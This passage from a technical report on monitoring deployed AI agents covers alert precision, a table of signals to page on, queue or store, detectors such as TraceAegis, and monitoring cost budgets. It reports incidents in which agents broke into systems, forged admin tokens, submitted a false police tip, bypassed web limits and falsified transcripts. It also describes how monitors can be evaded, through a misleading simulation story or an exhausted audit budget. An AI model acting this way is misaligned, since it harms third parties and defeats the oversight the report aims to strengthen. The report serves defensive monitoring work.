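In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

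One false submission went to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

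*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it.

An ordinary sensor would have had little to flag, because the agent's job was to visit web pages and do things on them, and a submitted form looks much like any other web request. An inline check that held every form on a real website for approval would probably have stopped this submission, but it would also have interrupted much of the agent's assigned work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a simpler solution for tests, but it wouldn't work for an agent that customers use to fill in forms.

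### What each of the five views would have caught

Identity monitoring could have caught the June compromise within minutes. The package server gained two administrator accounts that nobody had approved, and comparing its accounts with an approved register would have flagged both. Identity-related activity also triggered the alert on 19 July, but the shared login hid which agent was acting. In July, agents stole the server's signing key and used it to forge administrator tokens, which the server accepted as genuine. Forging a token doesn't require a new role or account, so a check of approved permissions might have missed them.

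OpenAI already had the kind of evidence that supporters of recording inside the agent ask for. The traces included agents' reasoning about the message board, and a task record would have shown that these agents were meant to work alone. But OpenAI lacked a person or program to read the traces in time. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

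Conventional security sensors probably did best at OpenAI, since they raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July. Elastic has matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules in its own products. Elastic is a vendor and had the benefit of hindsight, but its work supports the view that many of the steps were familiar. The sensors were less useful for explaining the activity, because a port sweep could be part of a permitted hacking exercise or the start of an escape, and telling which required knowing the task and its limits.

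A monitor model helped pick out the intrusion at Hugging Face from the daily noise, but Anthropic's offline monitors would probably have accepted Claude's story about a simulation. Hugging Face's model may have been harder to mislead because it worked on security records rather than an account written by the attacker. A monitor at OpenAI could have used both kinds of evidence, the network alert and the reasoning that explained it.

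Inline checks might have stopped the most damage. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its auto-review model, which examines risky tool calls in Codex, on recorded runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off because a hacking test has to let the model being tested hack. Anthropic's new classifier might avoid this problem because it looks for attempts to leave the test environment rather than for hacking in general.

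### Missing signals and signals nobody acted on

In some of these cases nobody received a warning, while in others people had one and responded late or not at all:

| Event | Warning at the time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use the message board and reach the internet, late May | An internal team noticed | About 40 days until OpenAI took the server offline |
| Agents create administrator accounts, 26 June | None reported | Almost 9 days until responders found an unauthorised account |
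| Port sweep, 27 June | Security alert | 8 days until OpenAI took the server offline |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Security alert | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping the runs |
| Claude breaks into real systems, January | None reported | About 7 months until Anthropic found the incident |
| False police tip, 18 July | None reported | 81 days until the police learned of it |

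OpenAI's most damaging delays came after people had noticed something. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the internal team's observation more than six weeks before. More sensors wouldn't have helped much if people had treated the extra alerts the same way. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic's long delays happened mainly because the company hadn't checked most of the relevant transcripts. Responding faster wouldn't have helped without wider coverage. But the company also found that automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, and that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives and left the environments in use.

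In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) describes the break-in as a security failure rather than evidence about AI capability, pointing out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach a shared component with network access. The missed chances in May and June support much of this argument, because an organisation could make the same mistakes with a human intruder.

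The agents' speed still mattered. In a passage that Willison quotes, Hugging Face warns that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A response time of five and a half hours might be reasonable against a person who spends days exploring a network, but on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets in less than half that time.

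## Which signals deserve an alert

OpenAI's on-call staff received a real alert on 27 June and mistakenly advised that the run could continue. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms a day will make such mistakes more often. A SOC therefore has to decide which events should alert someone immediately, which can wait for a reviewer, and which it only needs to log. The right choice depends heavily on how rare harmful runs are.

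### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs are harmful. Its monitor performs as well as the tuned gate that Zhang and colleagues tested at Purdue, which flagged 72.8% of harmful runs and 5.9% of harmless ones. An average day would look like this:

```
harmful runs flagged     10 × 0.728     =    7.3
harmless runs flagged    9,990 × 0.059  =  589.4
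precision                7.3 / (7.3 + 589.4)  =  1.2%
```

The analysts would get about 7 real alerts and 589 false ones. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 99 hours, or just over twelve eight-hour shifts.

Security teams had this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explained it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people who could get a false positive. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of looking at the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is. The same formula, Bayes' theorem, works for alerts:

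```
precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

p     share of runs that are harmful, here 0.001
TPR   share of harmful runs flagged
FPR   share of harmless runs flagged
```

Better detection hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all ten harmful runs at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 1.7%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about 7 of the 9,990 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, which is roughly 80 times lower than 5.9%.

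Most tests of agent monitors are too small to show whether a monitor's false alarm rate is that low. The Purdue test set had 68 harmless runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 1.5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.07%, a company would need about 4,100 harmless runs in a row without a false alarm. A company with this many agents produces that many runs in half a day, but somebody would have to confirm that they were harmless.

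Even a precision of 50% may be too low. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm that was false half the time. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

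Ten harmful runs a day is an assumption. If the company had one a day, the same monitor's precision would be about 0.12%.

### Page, queue or store

A company can base its alert rules on the number of alerts its staff can handle. If the retailer's analysts have time for 20 false alarms a day across 10,000 runs, the rules combined can flag at most about 0.2% of harmless runs.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) calls this a false-positive budget and argues against managing it with a single threshold, because deciding whether a person should look at an agent is different from deciding whether to take it offline. In its design, an agent whose drift score passes the threshold is reviewed but keeps working. A stronger response follows only if the score is more than 1.5 times the threshold.

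A SOC can sort signals into three levels. It makes sense to page someone when serious harm may already be under way and the signal rarely has an innocent cause. An event can go in a queue when a person needs to judge it but a few hours' delay is tolerable. The SOC should store events without alerting anyone when they are common and mean little without other evidence. For example, one Elastic rule collects Microsoft's sign-in risk detections so that analysts can compare them with other identity records, and its documentation says it is "not intended to be used as a standalone detection".

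These would be reasonable starting points for the retailer:

| Type | Signal | Log | Likely harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Agent reads sensitive data, then sends data outside | Trace or tool gateway, plus the mail log | It is replying to the customer whose data it read | Page if the task record doesn't cover the recipient; otherwise store |
| Action | Repeated refusals | Log of the inline check; cloud audit log | An update removed a permission the agent needs | Queue; page if a similar action then succeeds |
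| Action | Agent tries to change or delete logs | Access log of the log store; kernel sensor | A scheduled clean-up of old files | Page |
| Action | Agent scans network ports | Network sensor | An authorised security test | Page, unless the task allows it |
| Action | Sudden rise in sign-ins or model use | Sign-in log; model usage log | A sale or a product launch | Store; queue if it continues |
| Task | No traceable requester | Task records, compared with traces | An old scheduled job with no recorded owner | Queue; page if the agent can move money or delete data |
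| Task | Action outside the task's limits | Task record and tool call | The customer has two accounts | Queue if a check refused it; page if it ran |
| Task | Work after the task expired | Task record and trace | The agent resumed after a crash | Queue |
| Permission | Agent widens its own rights | Directory or cloud audit log | A deployment agent is setting up its own service | Page |
| Permission | Person widens an agent's rights without approval | Audit log, compared with the register | The register is out of date | Queue; page for administrator roles |
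| Permission | Unregistered agent | Sign-in logs and endpoint inventory, compared with the register | An employee is trying out a new tool | Queue; page if it has privileged credentials |
| Permission | New tool, or new outside address for a tool | Gateway log; the tool server's list | A routine update | Store |

A company can make some of these signals more reliable by banning the harmless actions that would trigger the same alerts. If the retailer enforces the Australian Signals Directorate's rule against agents changing their own privileges, its deployment agent has to ask a separate service for new rights. Any agent that then grants itself a role has either malfunctioned or come under attack. Similarly, if another program handles all log cleanup, an agent has no good reason to delete logs.

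The rule on self-granted rights should also cover indirect routes, such as an agent adding itself to a group, giving a role to its owner, or obtaining a token for a more powerful account. Google Cloud has detectors for agents that generate tokens for other accounts, but rates their findings as low severity by default. That rating may suit a developer's agent that manages several services. If a support agent that has never needed another account's token generates one, an analyst should probably review the finding the same day.

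Google also rates port scanning by an agent as low severity, but severity should depend on the agent's job as well as the event. A scan like the one behind the 27 June alert can be legitimate in a penetration test. A support agent has no reason to run one, so at the retailer a scan should page someone.

Google gives repeated refusals a medium rating, and its detector looks for permission errors across several services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to prioritize cases in which a guardrail fired or a person refused an action. The retailer could start by queuing any run with three refusals and then adjust the number. A misconfigured agent usually repeats the same failed call, while an agent looking for a way around a control is more likely to vary it.

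The SOC can find unregistered agents by comparing the register with Microsoft Defender's inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend denying access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. The employee with the new tool would then be refused at sign-in, and the SOC could treat the refusal as a request to register the agent.

### Single events, sequences and baselines

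Single-event rules, such as one for any deletion in the log store, are easy to run and to explain to an analyst, but they catch only the events someone thought to list. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the open-source security monitor Wazuh found 16 of 51 anomalous scenarios in computers' logs, and a language model from Meta found 45. Wazuh wrongly flagged one of 24 normal scenarios and the model flagged two, a difference that could easily be chance with so few normal scenarios.

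The retailer could write a sequence rule for data leaving the company:

```
in one run, or in runs linked by a parent task:
    an earlier step reads customer data
    a later step sends data to an outside address
    the task record doesn't cover that address
        -> page
```

The support agent looks up an account and emails a confirmation in nearly every run, so the rule would fire constantly without the third condition. The link to parent tasks also matters, because one agent could read the data and hand it to another agent to send.

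It also helps to know whether the data an agent sent out is the data it had read. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two tool calls when text from the start of one call's response appears in the other call's arguments. This would link a lookup that returned an account number to an email containing the same number. It would miss the link if the agent encoded or reworded the data first, so a missing link doesn't show that the transfer was safe.

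Comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. Axelsson says this approach could find new attacks and misuse of legitimate privileges, which a stolen support agent would involve. But an attacker can change an agent's behaviour slowly enough that the baseline comes to include the change. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection uses such a baseline to flag an agent that accesses unfamiliar resources or suddenly signs in more often. Its detections run offline, so they suit a review queue better than immediate alerts.

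Baselines may also give earlier warning. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated agents that shifted between permitted kinds of action before they began taking prohibited ones. A monitor that compared observed with expected behaviour gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for one that counted prohibited actions. Both had false-positive rates of 5% or less. But the simulation was built so that the early shift would always happen, and an agent following a hidden instruction may go from normal work to a harmful action in a single step.

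Single-event rules are enough to detect self-granted rights and changes to logs. Detecting repeated refusals and data transfers requires sequence rules, and detecting a rise in sign-ins requires a baseline. Detecting unregistered agents and tasks without a requester requires only a comparison with an approved list, a baseline that people wrote and can check.

### TraceAegis, a baseline of tool calls

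*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from agents' past tool calls. It needs only the calls' order, inputs and outputs, which a gateway can record, and not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and gets a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns what is normal in three steps:

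1. It sorts the tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them. The keyword tool comes first, the triage tool second and the 18 department tools third. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can go to orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round.
2. It divides each past run into short units, such as keywords, triage, orthopaedics.
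3. A language model writes a rule for each kind of unit. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the rule accepts either.

TraceAegis then checks the order of each new run and flags any unit it hasn't seen before. If the order is normal, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules. A run that sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the order check but fail the details check.

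The team generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong details. These are the results for the two language models that did best overall. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which fit a test with 300 abnormal and 300 harmless runs:

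| Agent and language model | Abnormal runs found by the model alone | Found with TraceAegis | Precision in the test | Implied false-positive rate | Precision if 1 run in 1,000 is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 92.7% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
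| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% |

TraceAegis helped the models find more abnormal runs, but its high precision depends on half the runs in the test being abnormal. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, about 97% or more of its alerts would be false, so it would be better used as one signal among several than as a reason to page someone.

The division into levels and units mattered most. Without it, the rules merged visits to several departments into one jumbled pattern, and recall with GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent fell from 97.0% to 57.7% and precision from 92.7% to 43.9%.

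Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which in one case led the agent to write its report before it finished checking its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this trial.

All three agents followed a largely fixed workflow, which is the best case for a baseline. New data can add relationships to the baseline but never remove them, so a harmful run that gets into the training data will keep looking normal. The check on details is also lenient, because a step matches if just one of its items is familiar.

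TraceAegis might still catch the $84 refund that the support agent paid for a parcel that had arrived on time. The order of the calls was normal, but in past runs refunds would have followed late deliveries. A rule learned from those runs could flag this refund even if nobody had predicted the customer's excuse.

### Newer tests of learned detectors

Zavrak compared detectors trained on examples of attacks and harmless runs. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used only tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of each call's arguments scored about 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, the best neural network reached 0.917 and a simpler decision-tree method reached 0.975. A SOC that stores only metadata to save space or protect privacy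 will therefore have a poor basis for this kind of detection.

The decision-tree method flagged 92.7% of attacked runs and 7.1% of harmless ones. On a second data set, with shorter runs and subtler attacks, four simple methods flagged 60–65% of attacked runs and 21–31% of harmless ones. The false-alarm rates on both data sets are far above 0.07%.

The detectors did worst when the attacker changed only the input to a tool. In one test, a neural network found just 37% of these cases, probably because swapping one file path for another hardly changes the text. Similarly, a learned detector could easily miss the $640 refund to the wrong account, but a rule that compares the account with the task record finds it every time.

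Zavrak also found a flaw in how people test such detectors. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 because it had learned which tools went with which task rather than how to recognize an attack. A detector that does well in a trial on a company's current tasks could therefore do much worse when the tasks change.

Published thresholds need a similar check. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined the code of detectors that look for intrusions in records of a computer's programs and files, the field that inspired TraceAegis. MAGIC set its threshold using the attack labels in the test data. ThreaTrace kept retraining until it found over 80% of the test attacks with a precision above 70%. A SOC doesn't know in advance which activity is an attack, so it should set a threshold on one period of its own records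 and measure the results on a later one.

### Agents whose tasks keep changing

A coding agent might fix a test on Monday, move a database on Tuesday and write documentation on Wednesday. A baseline built only from Monday's work will lead to an alert on Tuesday, but almost any action will fit a baseline that covers all three days, including much of what an attacker would do. A model update can also change how the agent does the same job, and the team may then have to collect a new baseline.

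One solution is to keep a separate baseline for each kind of task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running the same type of scenario repeatedly to measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, then treating larger differences as drift. The retailer could do this for late parcels, damaged goods and lost passwords. It would work less well for a task that comes up twice a year, because two runs give little evidence of what is normal.

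Another option is to compare an agent's behaviour with its purpose, which changes less often than its tasks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a profile of each agent from the organisation's policies and the agent's role and configuration. If these conflict, policies take priority, then the role, then the configuration. The profile lists the agent's mission, permitted work, tools, data and limits. A request to analyse a hidden instruction would fit a security agent's profile but not a travel planner's, even if neither agent had received such a request before.

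The Microsoft team tested this on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo. The detector had to identify the runs in which an attack had succeeded:

| What the detector compared the run with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the run itself | 0.843 |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 |
| The user's request (a monitor called AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 |
| The agent's profile | 0.949 |

The profile detector did best on this measure, but a SOC also has to choose a threshold. At the threshold the team used for all four detectors, 75.9% of the profile detector's alerts were correct, compared with 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's. The published figures imply that the profile detector flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, and AlignmentCheck about 1%. A higher threshold would reduce the profile detector's false alarms, and Copty and colleagues report that it did particularly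 well at low false-alarm rates.

The results are weak evidence about ordinary work, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack. Most of the other runs without a successful attack contained a failed one. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that such runs can mislead detectors that react to anything new, because the hidden instruction is present but the agent has ignored it. At the retailer, a failed injection is worth storing because it shows that someone is attempting an attack, but it shouldn't page anyone.

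A company could check an agent's work against both its profile and its task record, because each can reveal problems the other misses. If a customer asks the support agent to write an essay, the agent's work will match the request but not the profile. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, its work may look normal for a support agent but won't match the task.

An agent with varied tasks probably doesn't have a stable baseline for the order of its actions. It can have stable limits on its permissions, who may give it work, which machines it runs on and which outside addresses it may contact. For a coding agent, these limits are more useful to monitor than whether it has run a particular command before.

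### Combining a permission change with an odd task

Two weak signals can make a strong one if they rarely occur together by chance. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 runs a day, a flag from the monitor can serve as the sign of an odd task. Suppose that an unapproved permission change occurs in the 24 hours before 30% of harmful runs but only 0.5% of harmless ones. These two percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

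The monitor flags harmful runs about 12 times as often as harmless ones (72.8/5.9), and the permission change is 60 times as common before harmful runs as before harmless ones (30/0.5). If the two signals are unrelated within each group, the ratios multiply, so both signals occur together about 740 times as often with harmful runs. There are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one, so the odds that an alert requiring both signals is real are 740 to 999, a probability of about 43%.

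That works only if the signals really are unrelated in harmless runs, and often they won't be. When a company gives an agent a new duty, an administrator adds permissions and the agent starts doing unfamiliar work. If nobody updates the register, the change looks unapproved and the task looks odd, both for the same innocent reason. The effect on the alerts is large:

| Alert on | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
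|---|---|---|---|
| Odd task alone | 7.3 | 589 | 1.2% |
| Permission change alone | 3.0 | 50 | 5.7% |
| Both, if unrelated in harmless runs | 2.2 | 2.9 | 43% |
| Both, if the monitor flags half of the harmless runs that follow a change | 2.2 | 25 | 8.0% |
| Both, if the monitor flags all of them | 2.2 | 50 | 4.2% |

In the last case, alerting on the pair is worse than alerting on the permission change alone, because it removes none of the false alerts and misses some harmful runs. A second signal improves precision only if, among runs that already have the first signal, it is more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones.

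One event can also trigger several alerts. When an administrator adds an agent to a group, the directory's log rule and the drift check may both fire. Two monitor models that read the same trace can make the same mistake. A directory log and a trace corroborate each other better, because they record different things and an attacker would have to make both look normal.

The retailer can reduce the overlap by recording each new duty in the register before the agent starts work, so that the permission change counts as approved. It should also group alerts by agent. If somebody raises support-agent-07's refund limit and the agent then handles 50 complaints, the analyst needs one case about the limit, with any unusual refunds attached, instead of 50 alerts.

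Even when the signals are unrelated, the pair catches only about 2 of the 10 harmful runs. Seeing both signals together is a good reason to page someone, but it can't replace the other rules. The retailer could store the monitor's remaining flags and send an analyst only those that involve large payments or other actions hard to undo. The $640 refund would have triggered a page because it combined an unapproved permission change with an odd task.

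## How much monitoring overhead is acceptable

Monitoring adds overhead to every run, including the thousands that never produce an alert. It delays the agent's actions and uses processing power, model tokens, storage and analysts' time. These are worth considering separately because reducing one can increase another. For example, a fast but crude check reduces delay and token use but may give analysts twice as many false alarms.

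### Delay

Delay depends mainly on whether the agent has to wait for a model. Shah and Kathrotia found that the fixed-rule part of their scheme took only microseconds per record. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a slower check that pauses a coding agent's system calls and uses a model to judge any that its rules don't settle. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that replays parts of a run to check whether a hidden instruction is steering the agent.

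| What the company adds | Added time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Record of one transfer of information | 0.01–0.08 milliseconds | Shah and Kathrotia |
| Scan of one tool call before it runs | 8.3 milliseconds | Earlier work that Shah and Kathrotia cite |
| Model's decision on one system call | 3.3 seconds | *AgentBouncer* |
| All of AgentBouncer's checks on a coding task | 48 seconds, on top of 60 | *AgentBouncer* |
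| AgentSentry's defence on an attacked run | 24 seconds, on top of 26 | *AgentSentry* |

Sending a message to a separate checker adds very little delay. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cites measurements showing that each handoff between agents took about 7.2 milliseconds, or 0.11% of the total time. Nearly all the rest was time the models took to produce answers. A checker that only receives copies of messages adds no delay, but it can't stop anything before it happens.

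A developer who leaves a coding agent to work alone may not notice an extra 48 seconds, but the same delay would annoy a customer waiting for a refund. Some platforms also impose a limit. Copilot Studio's is one second, so a model that takes 3.3 seconds would miss it, and by default the tool would then run unchecked.

### Reusing earlier decisions

AgentBouncer would be unusable if the model had to check every system call. An average coding task in its tests required 28,167 system-call decisions, mostly about harmless reads of program files. A list of 60 permitted kinds of access settled 96.7% of them, and reused decisions settled another 3.3%, leaving only 7.8 per task for the model to check. Without the list and the reused decisions, the model's checks would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task, instead of 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

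The system caches each of the model's decisions and reuses it if the same request comes up again in that run. The model can also extend an approval to a whole folder. For instance, if a test writes one temporary file, the model may approve the rest of the folder because the test will probably write more files there.

The model sometimes approves too much. In one run, it let a harmless command read a file under /sys, where Linux keeps information about the machine, and extended the approval to all of /sys. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without a check. Overly broad approvals like this accounted for 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded, out of 340 attempted. The cache of approvals is emptied after each run, because access that one task needs may be suspicious in another.

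AgentSentinel, an earlier system, reduces overhead by caching decisions and setting what Zhang and colleagues call audit budgets. On 60 test tasks, it held 4,990 events for checking. Fixed rules settled 56% of them, cached decisions settled 14%, and the remaining 30% went to the model. An audit budget limits how long checks can delay one process. Once the process has used up its budget, AgentSentinel only logs its actions, so an attacker might try to exhaust the budget before doing anything harmful.

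In tests by AgentBouncer's developers on their own coding tasks, AgentSentinel made 63.7 model calls per task and increased the time by 356% and model costs by 364%. AgentBouncer increased the time by 79% and model costs by 38%. The developers were testing a competitor, which may have biased the comparison, but the gap is large, and much of it comes from the number of model calls.

Wrongful refusals are also overhead, and a check that adds no delay can still cause many of them. *AgentBouncer* reports that AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls, added almost no time in a test but made about 26% of harmless tool calls fail, partly because one rule blocked every use of Python. AgentBouncer's own list, without the model, stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 73% to 8%. With the model, 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed and 10.6% of attacks succeeded,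 compared with 99.4% of attacks when nothing checked the agent. These results seem worth 48 seconds for a coding agent.

### Processor load, tokens and storage

Tests of kernel sensors often report how much longer a task takes, which isn't the same as processor load. Zheng and colleagues ran three coding tasks three times each with and without AgentSight, which increased running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues later measured increases of 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on another machine. Their own tool, AgentLoupe, added more, 4.5% to 8.0%, because it also labels files and processes.

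An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model to respond, and a sensor can use the processor then without lengthening the task. Compiling software is a better test of overhead because it keeps the processor busy. AgentSight added 0.4% and 1.7% to compilation time in the two studies, and AgentLoupe added 7.7%. A company that runs many agents on one server should measure processor load directly, because other agents may need the processor while one waits.

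Monitor models can use as many tokens as the agent. AgentSentry's defence raised token use on attacked runs from 13,797 to 27,480. When the Purdue auditor checked every action, it used 47.8k tokens per run, including 21.1k that the provider had already processed and cached. Providers usually charge less for cached text and more for output, so total tokens only roughly indicate cost.

Monitoring can also save tokens. In one of Zheng and colleagues' case studies, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding harnesses using the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in tokens per solved task. A company that wants to lower its token bill might therefore save more by changing the harness than by cutting monitoring.

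Text records take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's averaged 524 bytes each. If each of 10,000 daily runs produced 50 records, the company would store about 262 megabytes a day, or 48 gigabytes in six months. Screenshots take up much more. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers with full screenshots would need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. At 500 megabytes per thousand, the same company would need about 46 terabytes for six months. Cropping the images or storing only what changed between them would reduce the storage needed.

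### A daily budget for 10,000 runs

The company in the earlier example, whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, could have a model audit every action, or use the tuned gate from the Purdue study to choose which actions to audit. This comparison assumes that the Purdue rates hold for the company's agents. It also assumes that each false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes, that an analyst costs $50 an hour, and that a million tokens cost $2. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure analysts' time.

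| Per day | Audit every action | Tuned gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 8.15 | 7.28 | 0.87 |
| False alarms | 1,179 | 589 | 589 |
| Analyst hours on false alarms | 196 | 98 | 98 |
| Tokens | 478 million | 146 million | 332 million |
| Cost of analysts and tokens | $10,780 | $5,204 | $5,576 |

The full audit costs $5,576 more a day and catches less than one extra harmful run a day, which comes to about $6,400 per extra run caught. That is well worth the money if a typical harmful run leaks customer records and costs $50,000, because the audit then prevents another $43,500 of losses a day. It isn't worth it if a typical harmful run is a $640 refund to the wrong account, because the audit then prevents only another $557 a day.

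For $640 refunds, even the tuned gate loses money, because it would prevent about $4,660 of losses but cost $5,204. The retailer would do better with a rule that compares the refund account with the task record. This rule uses no tokens and would rarely need an analyst.

Analysts account for about 90% of the cost in both columns, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the price of tokens. It is also the least certain number in the budget. The tuned gate's combined validation and test results suggest a false-alarm rate of roughly 12%. At that rate, the gate would raise about as many false alarms as the full audit did on the test set, and the full audit would cost less than $700 per extra harmful run caught. But the full audit may also have done worse on the validation set than on the test set, and Zhang and colleagues don't give its validation result.

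The choice also depends on what counts as an alarm. If three "suspicious" verdicts were no longer enough to flag a run, the full audit would have no advantage, however much overhead was acceptable, because it would catch 61.7% of harmful runs and flag 7.4% of harmless ones, while the tuned gate would catch 63.0% and flag 4.4%.

The budget leaves out interrupted work. If each flag shuts down the agent, the full audit would stop 1,179 harmless jobs a day and the tuned gate would stop 589. At a support desk, each stopped job means a customer has to start again or wait for a person.

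### When another check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for any new check. A company should add it if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

```
h × d × L × s  >  C

h   harmful runs a day that the check covers
d   share of them that this check catches
    and existing checks miss
L   average loss from one harmful run
s   share of that loss a catch prevents
C   daily cost of the check, including delay,
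    false alarms and interrupted work
```

The value of d has to be the share of harmful runs that the added monitor catches and existing monitoring misses. A second monitor model that makes the same mistakes as the first might catch 80% of harmful runs when tested alone, but almost none that the first misses.

The value of s depends on when the check happens. If the retailer can recover most mistaken refunds the next day, a nightly review might prevent most of the loss, but a review can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

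Suppose one of the retailer's agents can delete customer records and would wrongly do so about once every 1,000 days, losing the retailer $500,000 each time. A person reviews all ten deletions requested each day, spending five minutes on each, which costs about $42 a day. If the person refuses half of the wrongful deletions, the check prevents an expected loss of $250 a day. It would still prevent $68 a day if the person refused only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. A nightly review that caught half of the wrongful deletions but recovered only 5% of the loss from each would save about $13 a day.

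A company should put the most monitoring effort into checking irreversible actions before they run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval when a mistake would have serious consequences.

L is hard to estimate. OpenAI, for example, could not have looked up the average cost of its agents breaking into another company. It is often easier to calculate the loss at which a check would pay for itself, such as the $6,400 above, and then ask whether a harmful run could plausibly cost more. If the agent holds production credentials, it usually could.

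### Reviewing every run or only some

People who want every run reviewed can cite the six agencies' advice to monitor all agent operations, including internal processes. A gate can skip the decisive action, as the Purdue gate did in five harmful runs that the full audit caught, and a company can't know in advance which actions its gate will miss.

Having a model read everything is also fairly cheap. In the daily budget, the full audit's tokens cost $956, compared with $9,824 for analysts. A company could audit everything this way and send people only the most serious cases, much as OpenAI does with its coding agents.

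Supporters of selective review reply that a company can't practically hold every action until a model has reviewed it. Zhang and colleagues point out that one agent may produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of others are running. An attacker could also overload a monitor that reads everything. The six agencies warn of sponge attacks, which deliberately use up computing power or model calls. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could produce huge amounts of harmless text to keep the monitor busy. Each review also copies the customer's data into another model's input.

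The objection about delay applies to checks before an action, and much less to a review after the run. If the company can keep the number of alerts low, it seems sensible to have a model review every run afterwards. It also seems sensible to hold only the actions that would be hard to undo. The case for reviewing everything is strongest when an agent is new. The six agencies recommend giving agents access and autonomy in stages. During the first stage, a company could audit every action to find out what a gate would have missed, and then decide whether to rely on it.

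### What sampling can and can't do

Sampling means recording or reviewing only a fraction of events. A random sample is a good way to measure common problems. If agents skip the identity check in 4% of refunds, a reviewer who reads 500 refunds will find about 20 cases.

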